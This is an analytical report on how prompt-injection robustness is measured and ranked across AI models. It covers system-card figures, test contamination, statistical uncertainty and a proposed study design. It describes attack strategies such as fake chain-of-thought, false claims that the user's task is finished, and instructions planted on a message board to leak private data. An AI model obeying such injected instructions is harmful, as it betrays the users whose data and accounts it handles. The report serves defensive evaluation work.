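He et al. blame repetition. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing that trick than by looking for another. Both attackers have features that encourage variety, but these measure variety in wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

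To measure variety in strategy, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack diverts the agent, without details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring strategies. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained attacks from a method that neither RL-Hammer nor PISmith had used. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 as its Qwen collection grew, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine stages. A third attacker, which He and colleagues rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.60.

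This is decent evidence that both collections became repetitive, although it depends on a language model's grades. It doesn't explain why PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence, since both scores stalled. Benchmark builders could use the same method to check whether the last 500 attacks they added contain anything the first 500 didn't.

### How tests leak into training

The most familiar kind of contamination is public test cases in the training data. AgentDojo has been online since 2024, and *PIAtlas* (2026) gathers 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets into one free download. Anthropic trains its models partly on public web pages and filters the data, but it doesn't say in the Opus 5 system card whether it removes injection benchmarks. It is therefore quite possible that Opus 5 was trained on some of these test cases.

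Some results raise suspicion of leakage into training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports no failures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 949 cases with AgentDojo's standard template. But in tests by Gong and colleagues, the same model followed plainly worded, unrelated instructions in 15.5% of documents within three attempts. Training on the public template could explain the difference, but so could differences in harness, tasks and reasoning settings.

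Training on the same family of attacks is much better documented, at least in research. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a defence with 750 published attack templates. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) splits each of several public attack sets into training and test parts. This split is a fair test of whether a detector recognises new examples, but not new kinds of attack.

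An early version of OpenAI's GPT-Red discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which imitate the target model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Fake reasoning was also the most successful of the 27 strategies in the first Arena competition, so a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks may have an advantage on Arena attacks even if it has never seen those attacks.

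Different tests can also have a common origin. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from the Arena. When a model does well against both Shade and the IPI benchmark, the second result therefore confirms the first less strongly than it seems to. Gray Swan also used Claude models as targets when training the injection attacker used on Beam, so the report advises caution in comparing models.

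OpenAI's GPT-Red is the clearest example of an attack generator used for both training and evaluation. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI measured success rates in held-out environments, which guards against memorised scenarios, but the model may still have learned to recognise patterns typical of GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red had also finished its own training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6, so it had not adapted to the model's new defences. Retraining GPT-Red against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

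The gain may be partly specific to GPT-Red, since GPT-5.6 Sol barely improved on GPT-5.5 on the IPI benchmark (20.0% against 20.8% within 15 attempts). The comparison is imperfect, because the 0.05% is for direct injections and OpenAI had already used GPT-Red's predecessors to train GPT-5.5.

A private test can leak through model selection, even if none of its text enters the training data. Suppose a developer trains ten equally robust versions of a model, and attackers break each version in eight of 40 private scenarios on average. By luck, the best-scoring version will be broken in only about four. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, it will look about twice as resistant as an equally robust rival whose developer tested only one version.

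Developers reuse private tests. Anthropic ran the same 40 coding scenarios for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and Reflection says Gray Swan's tests continued throughout Beam's development. Neither company says it used these results to choose between versions, so tuning to the test is only a possibility. The companies could settle the question by publishing how many versions they tested and how they chose the one they released.

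### What the available checks can detect

| Kind of contamination | New scenarios, same attack source | Fresh attacks, unrelated source | Reworded twins | Canary strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cases in training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Training on the same attack family | No | Yes | No | No |
| Training against the grader | No | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated tuning on a private test | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

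The most common precaution is to keep test scenarios out of training. Anthropic says that its 129 browser environments are "never seen during training", but does not say this in its descriptions of the IPI benchmark. Even strict separation of scenarios does not ensure that the attacks are unfamiliar to the model. If the same red-teamers also write attacks for training, the model may recognise their style in the test.

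Reworded twins are new versions of public cases, with the same trick and goal but different wording, names and files. Suppose a new model's ASR is 1% on the originals and 9% on the twins. The twins might be better attacks, so testers also need to run both versions on a model that finished training before the benchmark came out. If that model's ASR is 30% on both, the new model was probably trained on the originals. A model trained on the trick in general would resist both versions, so twins can't detect training on the same family of attacks.

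A canary string is a random sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove those files, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. A model that completes it has almost certainly trained on text containing it. Failing to complete it is only weak evidence that the model hasn't trained on the attacks, because people copy attacks without the string and models don't memorise everything in their training data.

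Testing with new attacks from an unrelated source is the most convincing check for leakage. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week bug bounty with 11 new scenarios and hidden model names. Attacks succeeded 0.19% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 3.08% against GPT-5.5. Participants chose their own targets, which can bias the comparison, but the gap is large enough that Sonnet 5's lead on the IPI benchmark is unlikely to come only from training on that benchmark's attacks.

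*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a test in which the attacker tries to make the agent do something random and harmless instead of something malicious. A model can't resist these attacks by spotting malicious requests, and has to recognise that the instruction didn't come from the user. Automated attackers reliably tricked models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks, including Gray Swan's. The attackers were also stronger than in older tests, so the result doesn't show how much of that apparent robustness came from familiarity with known attacks.

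### When training on attacks spoils a comparison

Developers have good reason to train on realistic attacks, because real attackers reuse published tricks and a model that has learned to resist them is safer. OpenAI argues that human red-teamers can't produce attacks in the volume and variety that training needs, and reports that the training didn't reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities.

The benefits can also extend to unfamiliar attacks. He and colleagues trained models on their own, more varied collection, with a method that also rewards finishing the user's task. Adaptive attackers with about 250 tries per case then broke at most 10% of the 40 AgentDojo cases, even though the researchers had picked those cases because simple attacks worked on the untrained Qwen model. When not under attack, the trained Qwen model completed 64.95% of tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before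 training. None of the user tasks in the test had appeared in training.

If a comparison claims only that one model resists a particular set of attacks better than another, it doesn't matter how the model learned to do so. But a claim about attacks that nobody has tried yet relies on both scores being equally good predictions, and they aren't if only one of the models has trained on the test's attacks, on close variants of them, or against their generator. That model may still be the more resistant one, but the test exaggerates its lead by an unknown amount.

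OpenAI's GPT-Red scores are therefore useful, with some caution, for tracking progress across OpenAI's models, but not for ranking them against Anthropic's. The IPI benchmark is a better basis for that comparison, though each developer would first need to disclose whether it has trained on Arena attacks.

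## Rankings published by developers, government evaluators and security firms

Most published comparisons of leading models come from the companies that make them. Anthropic and OpenAI test each new model before release and report the results in a system card, a safety document released with the model. The same model's score can change severalfold from one card to the next.

The most detailed results are in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. These models have successors, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. A ranking of the older models doesn't carry over to the new ones.

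Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is the public version, with stricter safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

### What the cards disclose

| Test | Attacks and scenarios | Attempts per scenario | How the attacks relate to the tested model | Safeguards | Rival companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPI benchmark, Opus 5 card | 1,130 attacks, 28 scenarios | Up to 15 | Fixed | Off for Claude, unknown for rivals | Yes |
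| IPI benchmark, Fable 5.1 card | 1,804 attacks, 37 scenarios | Up to 15 | Fixed | General misuse filters for Claude, unknown for rivals | Yes |
| IPI benchmark, GPT-6 Astra card | 1,810 attacks, number of scenarios not given | Up to 15 | Fixed | On for Astra | No |
| OpenAI's indirect tests | Not given | Averaged per query | Generated by GPT-Red, which also helps train the models | Not given | No |
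| Shade, coding | 40 scenarios | 200 | Developed on earlier Claude models | On and off | No |
| Shade, computer use | 14 scenarios | 200 | Tuned on the test scenarios | On and off | No |
| Anthropic's browser test | 129 scenarios, later 110 | 10 | Developed on Opus 4.7, according to the later card | On and off | No |

Only the IPI benchmark, Gray Swan's collection of replayed competition attacks, includes models from rival companies. Even so, disclosure has improved since early 2026, when VentureBeat noted that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 broke down attack success rates by type of agent but OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 didn't.

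Anthropic and OpenAI report their prompt injection rates without confidence intervals, although both use intervals elsewhere. Anthropic gives a margin of error for a test of 120 conversations about elections, and OpenAI gives 95% intervals for fixed jailbreaks. Anthropic bolds the best score in its injection tables and warns in the caption that the bolding ignores the margin of error.

The tables also leave out utility, so a low ASR could partly reflect an agent that gets less done.

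### One benchmark, two sets of scores

In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was the most robust model it had evaluated on the indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark. The most robust model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark. By the time of the Fable 5.1 card, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and about 670 more attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) within 15 attempts on both versions of the benchmark.

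| Model | Original set | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Mythos 5 (original set), Fable 5 (larger set) | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% (OpenAI's card) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% (OpenAI's card) |

Opus 5's score more than doubled. If attacks in the original 28 scenarios still succeeded 2.0% of the time on average, those in the nine new ones must have succeeded about 13.5% of the time.

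But the test conditions changed too. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave on its filters for dangerous cybersecurity and biology requests. When a filter flags a request, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 5.5% on the original set, so its answers could also have raised the score. Without results for each scenario, outsiders can't separate the two explanations.

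In the July card, Anthropic wrote that attacks were ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. On the larger set, the two companies' figures give a ratio of less than six. Such ratios are unstable when the smaller number is close to zero. With 28 scenarios, a model that always failed in one and never in the others would score 3.6%, so Opus 5's 2.0% is less than a single scenario can add to the score.

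The figures of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5 come from two different cards. The attack sets are almost the same size and come from the same two rounds of competition, so they are probably nearly identical. However, OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Gray Swan tested Opus 5 with the general misuse filters but without Anthropic's protections against injection. The comparison is therefore neither between the bare models nor between the products customers use. The missing protections probably put Opus 5 at a disadvantage.

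The gap is also small for a benchmark of 37 scenarios, assuming OpenAI's version has the same number. In the worst case, where the attack in each scenario either always succeeds within 15 attempts or never does, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 8 points in Astra's favour to 15 in favour of Opus 5. The real interval is narrower because many attacks succeed only sometimes and both models faced the same scenarios. But it would have to be about a third as wide as in the worst case for the gap to be significant.

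Fable 5.1's score of 1.0% looks more reliable, even though it is based on very few successes. Anthropic reports five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or about 190 runs per scenario. By the usual formula for ASR@k, each success adds roughly 0.2 percentage points to the ASR within 15 attempts. If the runs are independent, five successes are compatible with a score from 0.3% to 2.5% on these scenarios. That range is below the measured scores for Opus 5 and Astra, but new scenarios could still change the result, as they may have done for Opus 5.

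Most of Fable 5.1's failures came in scenarios where the agent operates a graphical interface. Its ASR within 15 attempts was 4.1% there, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Gray Swan didn't test Qwen 3.8, another model on the same chart, on the graphical scenarios. Without those scenarios, Fable 5.1's overall ASR would have been below 0.3% instead of 1.0%, so Qwen's score isn't comparable with the others.

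Anthropic concludes that all the Claude models are "substantially more robust than other frontier models". The gap between Fable 5, at 6.5%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, equals one scenario out of 37. The evidence is much stronger against the other rivals, most of which scored between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's comparison presumably did not include GPT-6 Astra, since at 8.5% it would have been the strongest rival.

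The reported ASR also depends on how Gray Swan averages the results. Anthropic gives Fable 5 an ASR of 0.6% for a single attempt, but also says that attacks succeeded in 1.13% of runs that an older model answered and 1.43% of the rest. If every run counted equally, the overall ASR would fall between those two figures. Gray Swan probably gives each scenario equal weight, however many attacks it contains.

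### When another model answers

In Anthropic's coding tests, the change in conditions affected the ranking far more. The scores below are from attacks by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The models had thinking enabled but no probes (safeguards that inspect tool results for injected instructions).

| Model | Opus 5 card | Fable 5.1 card | Share answered by Opus 4.8 in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
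| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 scenarios | 0.3%, 7 scenarios | None |
| Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 scenarios | 2.68%, 27 scenarios | 57% |
| Mythos 5 (earlier), Fable 5 (later) | 0.45%, 8 scenarios | 9.70%, 31 scenarios | 99% |
| Fable 5.1 | – | 9.26%, 31 scenarios | 95% |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but the attack success rate (ASR) is more than 20 times as high in the later test. The filters sent almost every coding request to Opus 4.8, so the scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are mostly scores for Opus 4.8, whose own ASR in the July card was 7.03%.

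The 9.26% still matters to someone deciding whether to buy Fable 5.1, because customers face the same filters. But it doesn't show that the new model is worse at resisting injections than Sonnet 5. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove resistance either, because the filter doesn't choose requests at random, and the ones it lets through may come from easier scenarios.

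Fallback also affected the browser test, where Anthropic found 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 1,100 attempts. Twenty succeeded after the session had switched to Opus 4.8, and one after it had switched to Opus 5. The other eight give an ASR of about 0.9% for the sessions that stayed with Fable 5.1. Its published score of 2.64% is slightly worse than the 2.09% for Opus 5, but Fable 5.1 might score better than Opus 5 without fallback.

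On the IPI benchmark, by contrast, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded at nearly the same rate with fallback (0.06% of runs) as without it (0.07%). The first figure is a single success in 1,653 runs, so the true rates could still differ by a fairly large amount.

### A stronger version of the same attacker

Gray Swan then trained Shade for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test unusually favorable to the attacker but plans to use it as its main coding benchmark. These scores are also for models with thinking enabled.

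| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Newer attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes on | Newer attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |

Without probes, Opus 5 fell from second place to last. Chance is unlikely to explain why it and Fable 5.1 swapped order. With the older attacker, the gap between the two models would be statistically significant unless the correlation between attempts in the same scenario exceeded about 0.4. With the newer attacker, the gap was 34 points, which would be significant however strong that correlation was.

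Fable 5.1's attack success rate of 56.87% depends mainly on how often the cybersecurity filter passed a request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and attacks on those succeeded roughly 90% of the time. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A change to the filter could move the score by tens of percentage points without any change to Fable 5.1.

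The newer attacker also revealed a 71-point difference between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 that was barely visible in the older attacker's July results. Fallback complicates this comparison, because Opus 4.8 may have answered many of the requests sent to Opus 5. But if Opus 4.8 answered 57% of them, as in the older test, attacks on Opus 5 itself must have succeeded at least 79% of the time.

Switching on the probes removes most of this difference. They cut the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Sonnet 5. In this test, Sonnet 5 is much more resistant than Opus 5 on its own, but the two systems are nearly level when the probes are on.

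Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate of the four systems with probes on. It leads Sonnet 5 by three points, but attackers broke it in 36 scenarios, compared with 35 for Sonnet 5. The lead is not statistically significant if the correlation between attempts in the same scenario exceeds about 0.03, so it would be safer to call the two systems tied.

Counting broken scenarios does little to distinguish the models against the newer attacker. Without probes, the attacker broke 36 of 40 scenarios for Sonnet 5 and 38 to 40 for each of the other three models, although their attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 19% to 91%.

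### Differences with no obvious cause

Some results in the cards happen to indicate how noisy the tests are. In the July coding test, attackers broke Mythos 5 in 8 scenarios without probes and 11 with them, although the total number of successes fell slightly, from about 36 to 33. A probe can only block an attack or leave it alone, so it is hard to see how adding one could make three more scenarios vulnerable.

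The same thing happened in the later card. With thinking off, the older attacker broke Sonnet 5 in 4 scenarios without probes and 7 with them. If scenario counts can shift by three in the wrong direction, Sonnet 5's one-scenario lead over Mythos 5 in July is no basis for ranking them.

In earlier cards, runs marked "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. Gray Swan found the labelling error and reran the tests. Anthropic attributes the error to a change in its API's default settings. The earlier computer-use comparison of Opus 5 "with" and "without" thinking had therefore compared two forms of thinking.

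In the corrected computer-use test, 5 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking and about 100 without it. The 5 successes came from one scenario and the other 100 or so from four, so the test's 14 scenarios are too few to be sure that thinking helps Opus 5. The newer coding attacker gives stronger evidence that thinking helps Sonnet 5, with an attack success rate of 19.47% with thinking and 40.30% without. Opus 5's rate was higher with thinking (90.93%) than without (84.94%), but that gap could easily be noise. A ranking made with thinking on may therefore not hold when a customer turns it off to save money.

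Opus 5 also scored differently on two computer-use tests that reportedly used the same scenarios and thinking setting. About 15 attempts succeeded in the July card and 5 in the later one. Treating all 2,800 attempts as independent would give a p-value of about 0.04, making the same model appear significantly more resistant in the later test, but all the successes in each test came from a single scenario. Fallback may also explain some of the change.

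The biggest unexplained change is in Anthropic's browser test. In July, attacks against Mythos 5 had a 29.7% success rate and broke it in 71 of 129 scenarios. In the later card, attacks against Fable 5 had a 6.04% success rate and broke it in 18 of 110. Dropping 19 scenarios can't account for this, because at least 52 of the 71 would have remained. The filters, the harness settings or the attacks must have contributed to the drop, and Anthropic doesn't say which.

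The later card also describes the attacks more clearly. Anthropic had called the July evaluation adaptive, but the later one used transferred attacks, which testers developed on Opus 4.7 and then applied to the newer models.

Sonnet 5 nevertheless beat the Mythos and Fable versions of the model both times. In the later test, attackers broke Sonnet 5 in 2 scenarios and Fable 5 in 18 (p < 0.001). The ranking was reversed on the original IPI benchmark, but Mythos 5's lead there is less than the weight of one scenario and may be due to chance.

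When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it highlighted that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. A customer planning to use the model in a browser would have learned more from the browser test.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI reports its internal results as the share of attacks resisted. In indirect tests with GPT-Red, that share rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. The ASR therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction.

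On the IPI benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a little over threefold. The two improvements aren't directly comparable, because counting success over 15 attempts tends to shrink the ratio between models' rates. But the difference is another sign that some of the improvement may be specific to GPT-Red's attacks, which OpenAI uses in training.

OpenAI took more care with its fixed jailbreak tests, where half the prompts came from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data. It describes no such split for the prompt injection results.

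A newer model isn't necessarily more resistant, either. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol's resistance were 97.13% against indirect attacks and 99.99% against direct ones. Its indirect ASR of 2.87% is almost 14 times Astra's, if the tests are the same, and close to the 2.94% that TechRepublic gives for the older GPT-5.6 Luna.

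Of the three GPT-5.6 variants (Sol, Terra and Luna), Luna was the most resistant in OpenAI's indirect tests and the least resistant on the IPI benchmark. The two orderings aren't equally well supported. With 28 scenarios, the 24-point IPI gap between Sol and Luna is at about the threshold of statistical significance even if attacks in each scenario either always succeed or always fail, so the gap is probably real. Terra ranked between them on IPI, and its gap with either one could be due to chance.

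In OpenAI's tests, Sol and Luna differ by 0.83 points. That difference would be statistically significant with more than about 3,600 independent attempts on each model, but OpenAI hasn't published how many attempts it made. OpenAI also averages per query, whereas the IPI figures are based on allowing 15 attempts.

OpenAI also warns that the figures for older models in a new card may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the ones it published at launch. The rise in Sol's IPI score from 20.0% to 27.0% could therefore be due to changes in the attacks, the safeguards or Sol itself.

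The Astra card includes another relevant test in its alignment section. Testers gave an agent a browsing task but no internet access. It could reach only a simulated message board, where they had planted instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time and Astra never did. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, so Astra's result isn't due to missing the text.

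This is an indirect prompt injection, although it isn't labelled as one. Sol's 52% is far from the 3.77% in the test that OpenAI does label as indirect prompt injection. The testers had repeatedly revised the environment to provoke the behaviour, so 52% isn't an estimate of how often Sol would fail in ordinary use. If they watched Sol's behaviour while revising the environment, the test may also have been harder for Sol than for Astra.

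Still, Astra did better than Sol in the GPT-Red test, on the IPI benchmark and on the message board. The IPI gap alone would be statistically significant even if the attacks in each of the 37 scenarios either all succeeded or all failed. The agreement among the three tests makes OpenAI's claim of progress between these two models more convincing than its score of 99.79% alone.

OpenAI has stopped reporting two older injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score near the maximum. Anthropic retired the ART benchmark for the same reason. Replacing such tests is sensible, but it leaves buyers with few results that cover several generations of models from both companies.

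### American and Chinese models

Government institutes could compare models without a developer's interest in the outcome. CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, reported in its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek that agents using the company's R1-0528 model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using US frontier models. As a US government agency, however, CAISI has some interest in how American and Chinese products compare.

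A result about one company's model can't support a ranking of countries. The *LivePI* benchmark tested two Chinese models and three American ones. In total, attacks succeeded in 75 of 338 cases (22.2%) against the Chinese models and 114 of 507 (22.5%) against the American ones, but results varied within each group. Kimi K2.5 ranked second, behind Claude Opus 4.6, while GLM-5 was level with the two weaker American models.

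That test didn't include DeepSeek's models, so its results don't contradict CAISI's. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, a DeepSeek model again stood out as the easiest to attack, while the other two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, were much closer to the American ones.

So a company choosing between suppliers would learn little from averages by country. The *LivePI* averages also depend heavily on which models the testers selected, because each country has only two or three. Replacing Gemini with another American model, or including DeepSeek, would change them.

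### Firms with something to sell

Security firms can test models that their developers would prefer not to compare, but the firms have commercial interests too. *Inside Claude Fable 5* (Alfasi, 2026) describes a test by Reco, which sells security for online business software. Reco ran 431 evaluations covering 99 attack scenarios and ten types of business agent, and published the results five days after the model's launch.

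A security firm has a commercial interest in agents looking vulnerable, which is a reason to examine its method and raw results but not to assume they are wrong. Reco's sample is large enough to estimate one model's attack success rate (ASR) roughly, but not to detect small differences. If 10% of its attacks succeeded, treating all 431 evaluations as independent would give a 95% interval of 7.5% to 13.2%. Treating only the 99 scenarios as independent would widen it to 5.5% to 17.5%.

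The results for each type of agent would be less precise. If the evaluations were split evenly, each type would have about 43, so a type with no successful attacks could still have a true ASR of almost 7%. Only a large difference between two types' results would therefore support a claim that Fable 5 is safe as one kind of business agent but dangerous as another.

Gray Swan's interests are more complicated. It develops automated attack tools, runs the competitions that supply the IPI attacks, and tests models for the developers that appear in the rankings. Its reputation depends on finding weaknesses, but it might test more gently to stay on good terms with those developers.

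The published results don't suggest that Gray Swan has gone easy on Anthropic. Its stronger attacker raised the ASR against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93%, and Gray Swan identified the thinking error in its own evaluations. But outsiders can't check how it selects attacks. Anthropic seems unsure how Gray Swan tested other companies' models, writing that "it is our understanding" that the tests used their public endpoints. Those endpoints may or may not include safeguards.

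Results can also lose details when another site republishes them. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists the five *LivePI* rates as a leaderboard and labels every entry "Base LLM", although a large part of the total for Opus 4.6 came from the way the harness passed group-chat messages to the model. It also ranks the bottom three models separately, at 27.2%, 27.8% and 29.6%, although those rates are too close to rank.

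## A study design that could support a ranking

Suppose a company wants to choose among four current models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight Kimi models. The study below could rank them or show that they are too close to rank. Its numbers of scenarios, searches and attempts are one workable choice, which testers should adjust after a pilot.

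### The claim

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining exactly what a test measures before comparing rates. This design measures the probability that one search run of up to 20 attempts gets the agent to carry out the attacker's goal in an office or coding task new to both the model and the attacker. The smallest difference that matters is five percentage points.

Whether a five-point difference matters depends on how many attackers the buyer expects. A company that expects 200 determined attackers a year, each making about 20 attempts, would have about ten fewer break-ins a year with the better model. A company that expects ten such attackers would probably see no difference in a given year and could reasonably choose on price.

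Because the claim covers new tasks, the analysis has to account for how the results could vary with the choice of scenarios. *New Report* (February 2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which covers only the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which also covers similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

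### Conditions

The testers make two comparisons. The model comparison runs all four models in the same harness with safeguards off, for companies that build their own agents. The product comparison runs each model in its developer's harness with safeguards on, for companies that buy agents ready-made. A model could rank high in one and low in the other, so nobody should average the two results.

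Switching safeguards off can be hard because some run on the developer's servers, where only the developer can disable them. Kurakin and colleagues could test Gemini models without these safeguards because they work at Google. Resellers can add their own safeguards. When Chen and colleagues tested AutoInject on Claude 3.5 Sonnet through the reseller OpenRouter, the service put an Amazon filter in front of the model, which probably lowered the attack success rate. Testers should connect to each developer directly, request a dated model version, and get written confirmation of which safeguards are active. If a developer refuses, testers can still include its model in the product comparison.

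Companies label reasoning effort on different scales, so for each model, testers can pick the setting whose average reasoning length on clean tasks is closest to a common target. They should also hide every model's reasoning from the attacker, since it would otherwise be visible for open-weight models but not for most closed ones. All four Gemini models that Kurakin and colleagues tested were easier to break when the attacker could read their reasoning. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of scenarios broken within 150 queries rose from 27% to 39%.

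The study needs separate runs to measure utility without an attack. *AgentSecBench* (2026) pairs each attacked task with a version that has the same instructions and permitted content but no planted text. The study would run each of these unattacked versions three times per model.

### Three hundred new scenarios

The testers write 300 scenarios after the newest of the four models has come out. That many is feasible, since the evaluations in *SecPO* (2026) draw on a collection of 1,838 agent scenarios. Thirty people could write ten each, so the testers could check whether scenarios by the same author give similar results. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming agents, 84 tasks share 11 game worlds, but results from the same world were no more alike than results from different worlds, so sharing an author may not make results more alike either.

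Model rankings can depend on where the attack is placed and how close its goal is to the user's task, so the study should vary both. It could place the attack in tool outputs in 200 scenarios and in tool descriptions in another 100. In half of each group, the attack's goal would be close to the user's task. The study should use programmed checks, rather than a language model, to determine whether the attack worked.

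Some of the attacker's goals can be harmless. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, for example, one goal was to log a blood pressure reading while the user booked a tutor. But buyers care about harm, and a model might follow a harmless instruction yet refuse a dangerous one, so at most half the goals should be harmless.

Each attempt also sends the scenario to the developer's servers, so after the study the testers should assume that future models may have been trained on it.

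### Attackers with no ties to the tested models

For continuity with older results, each model faces AgentDojo's 949 standard pairings once. These results play no part in the ranking.

The ranking depends on adaptive searches, run afresh against every model by two attackers. One rewrites whichever attack came closest to succeeding, and the other tries many different techniques. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an attacker of the second kind, which works through 132 ways of constructing an injection. Each search here is limited to 20 attempts, so the second attacker would try a random sample of the 132, in the same order for all four models.

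Neither attacker should use a model from any of the four companies or have supplied training data for those companies' models. Damianakis and Psounis used the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B to write the attacks for both targets, so that differences in the results would reflect the targets and not the attacker. But Qwen3.6-35B was also one of the targets.

Keeping the attacker independent of the models being ranked weakens the attacks, because the strongest attackers use the strongest models. In the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, an attacker using Gemini 4 Argon broke that model in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries, while attackers using Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 succeeded in only about 3%. *AutoPI* had similar trouble with Claude Haiku 5.5. Its widest search broke 6 of 97 AgentDojo scenarios in up to 529 attempts each, and the benchmark's standard template had already broken four of those six on the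 first attempt.

The study could therefore end with several models whose attack success rates are too close to zero to rank. A pilot with 40 extra scenarios and an older, weaker model would show whether the attackers are strong enough. If they aren't, each of the four tested models could serve as an attacker, and the testers could compare any two models using only attackers from the other two companies. Different pairs would then face different attackers, so the results might not form a consistent order.

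Attackers also must not learn from one scenario to the next. An attacker that learns is more realistic, but its results depend on the order of the scenarios and are no longer independent. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an attacker using Gemini 4 Argon in 35% of scenarios when the attacker began each one with no list of strategies, but in only 5% when the attacker could add strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. The ready-made list that Kurakin and colleagues used in most of their tests is also a problem for a ranking, because they had built it by attacking an older Gemini model.

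Finally, each scenario gets a control search that repeats the starting attack 20 times without feedback, because repetition alone can produce a high success rate. For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues showed that asking Llama 2 7B the plain harmful questions 50 times each, at a high temperature, succeeded on 83% of them, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in an earlier study.

### The budget

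| Part of the study | Calculation | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 40 scenarios × 2 searches × 20 attempts × 5 models | 8,000 |
| Adaptive searches, model comparison | 300 × 5 × 20 × 4 | 120,000 |
| Longer searches on a random subset | 75 × 2 × 130 extra attempts × 4 | 78,000 |
| Control without feedback | 300 × 1 × 20 × 4 | 24,000 |
| AgentDojo | 949 × 4 | 3,796 |
| Adaptive searches, product comparison | 300 × 2 × 20 × 4 | 48,000 |
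| Clean tasks, both comparisons | 300 × 3 × 4 × 2 | 7,200 |
| Total | | 288,996 |

The true total would be lower, because a search stops when it succeeds.

Prices change often, so the costs here are only an illustration. A run that reads 30,000 tokens at $5 per million and writes 2,000 at $25 per million would cost $0.20, and the whole study would cost about $58,000. Long coding tasks could use ten times as many tokens, raising the total to about $580,000. If each scenario takes a skilled writer four hours at $100 an hour, the 340 scenarios add $136,000. These figures exclude the attackers' own computing.

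These prices also determine how many searches to run per scenario. If results from different searches in the same scenario have correlation ρ, the most efficient number is

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of writing a scenario}}{\text{cost of one search on all models}}\times\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

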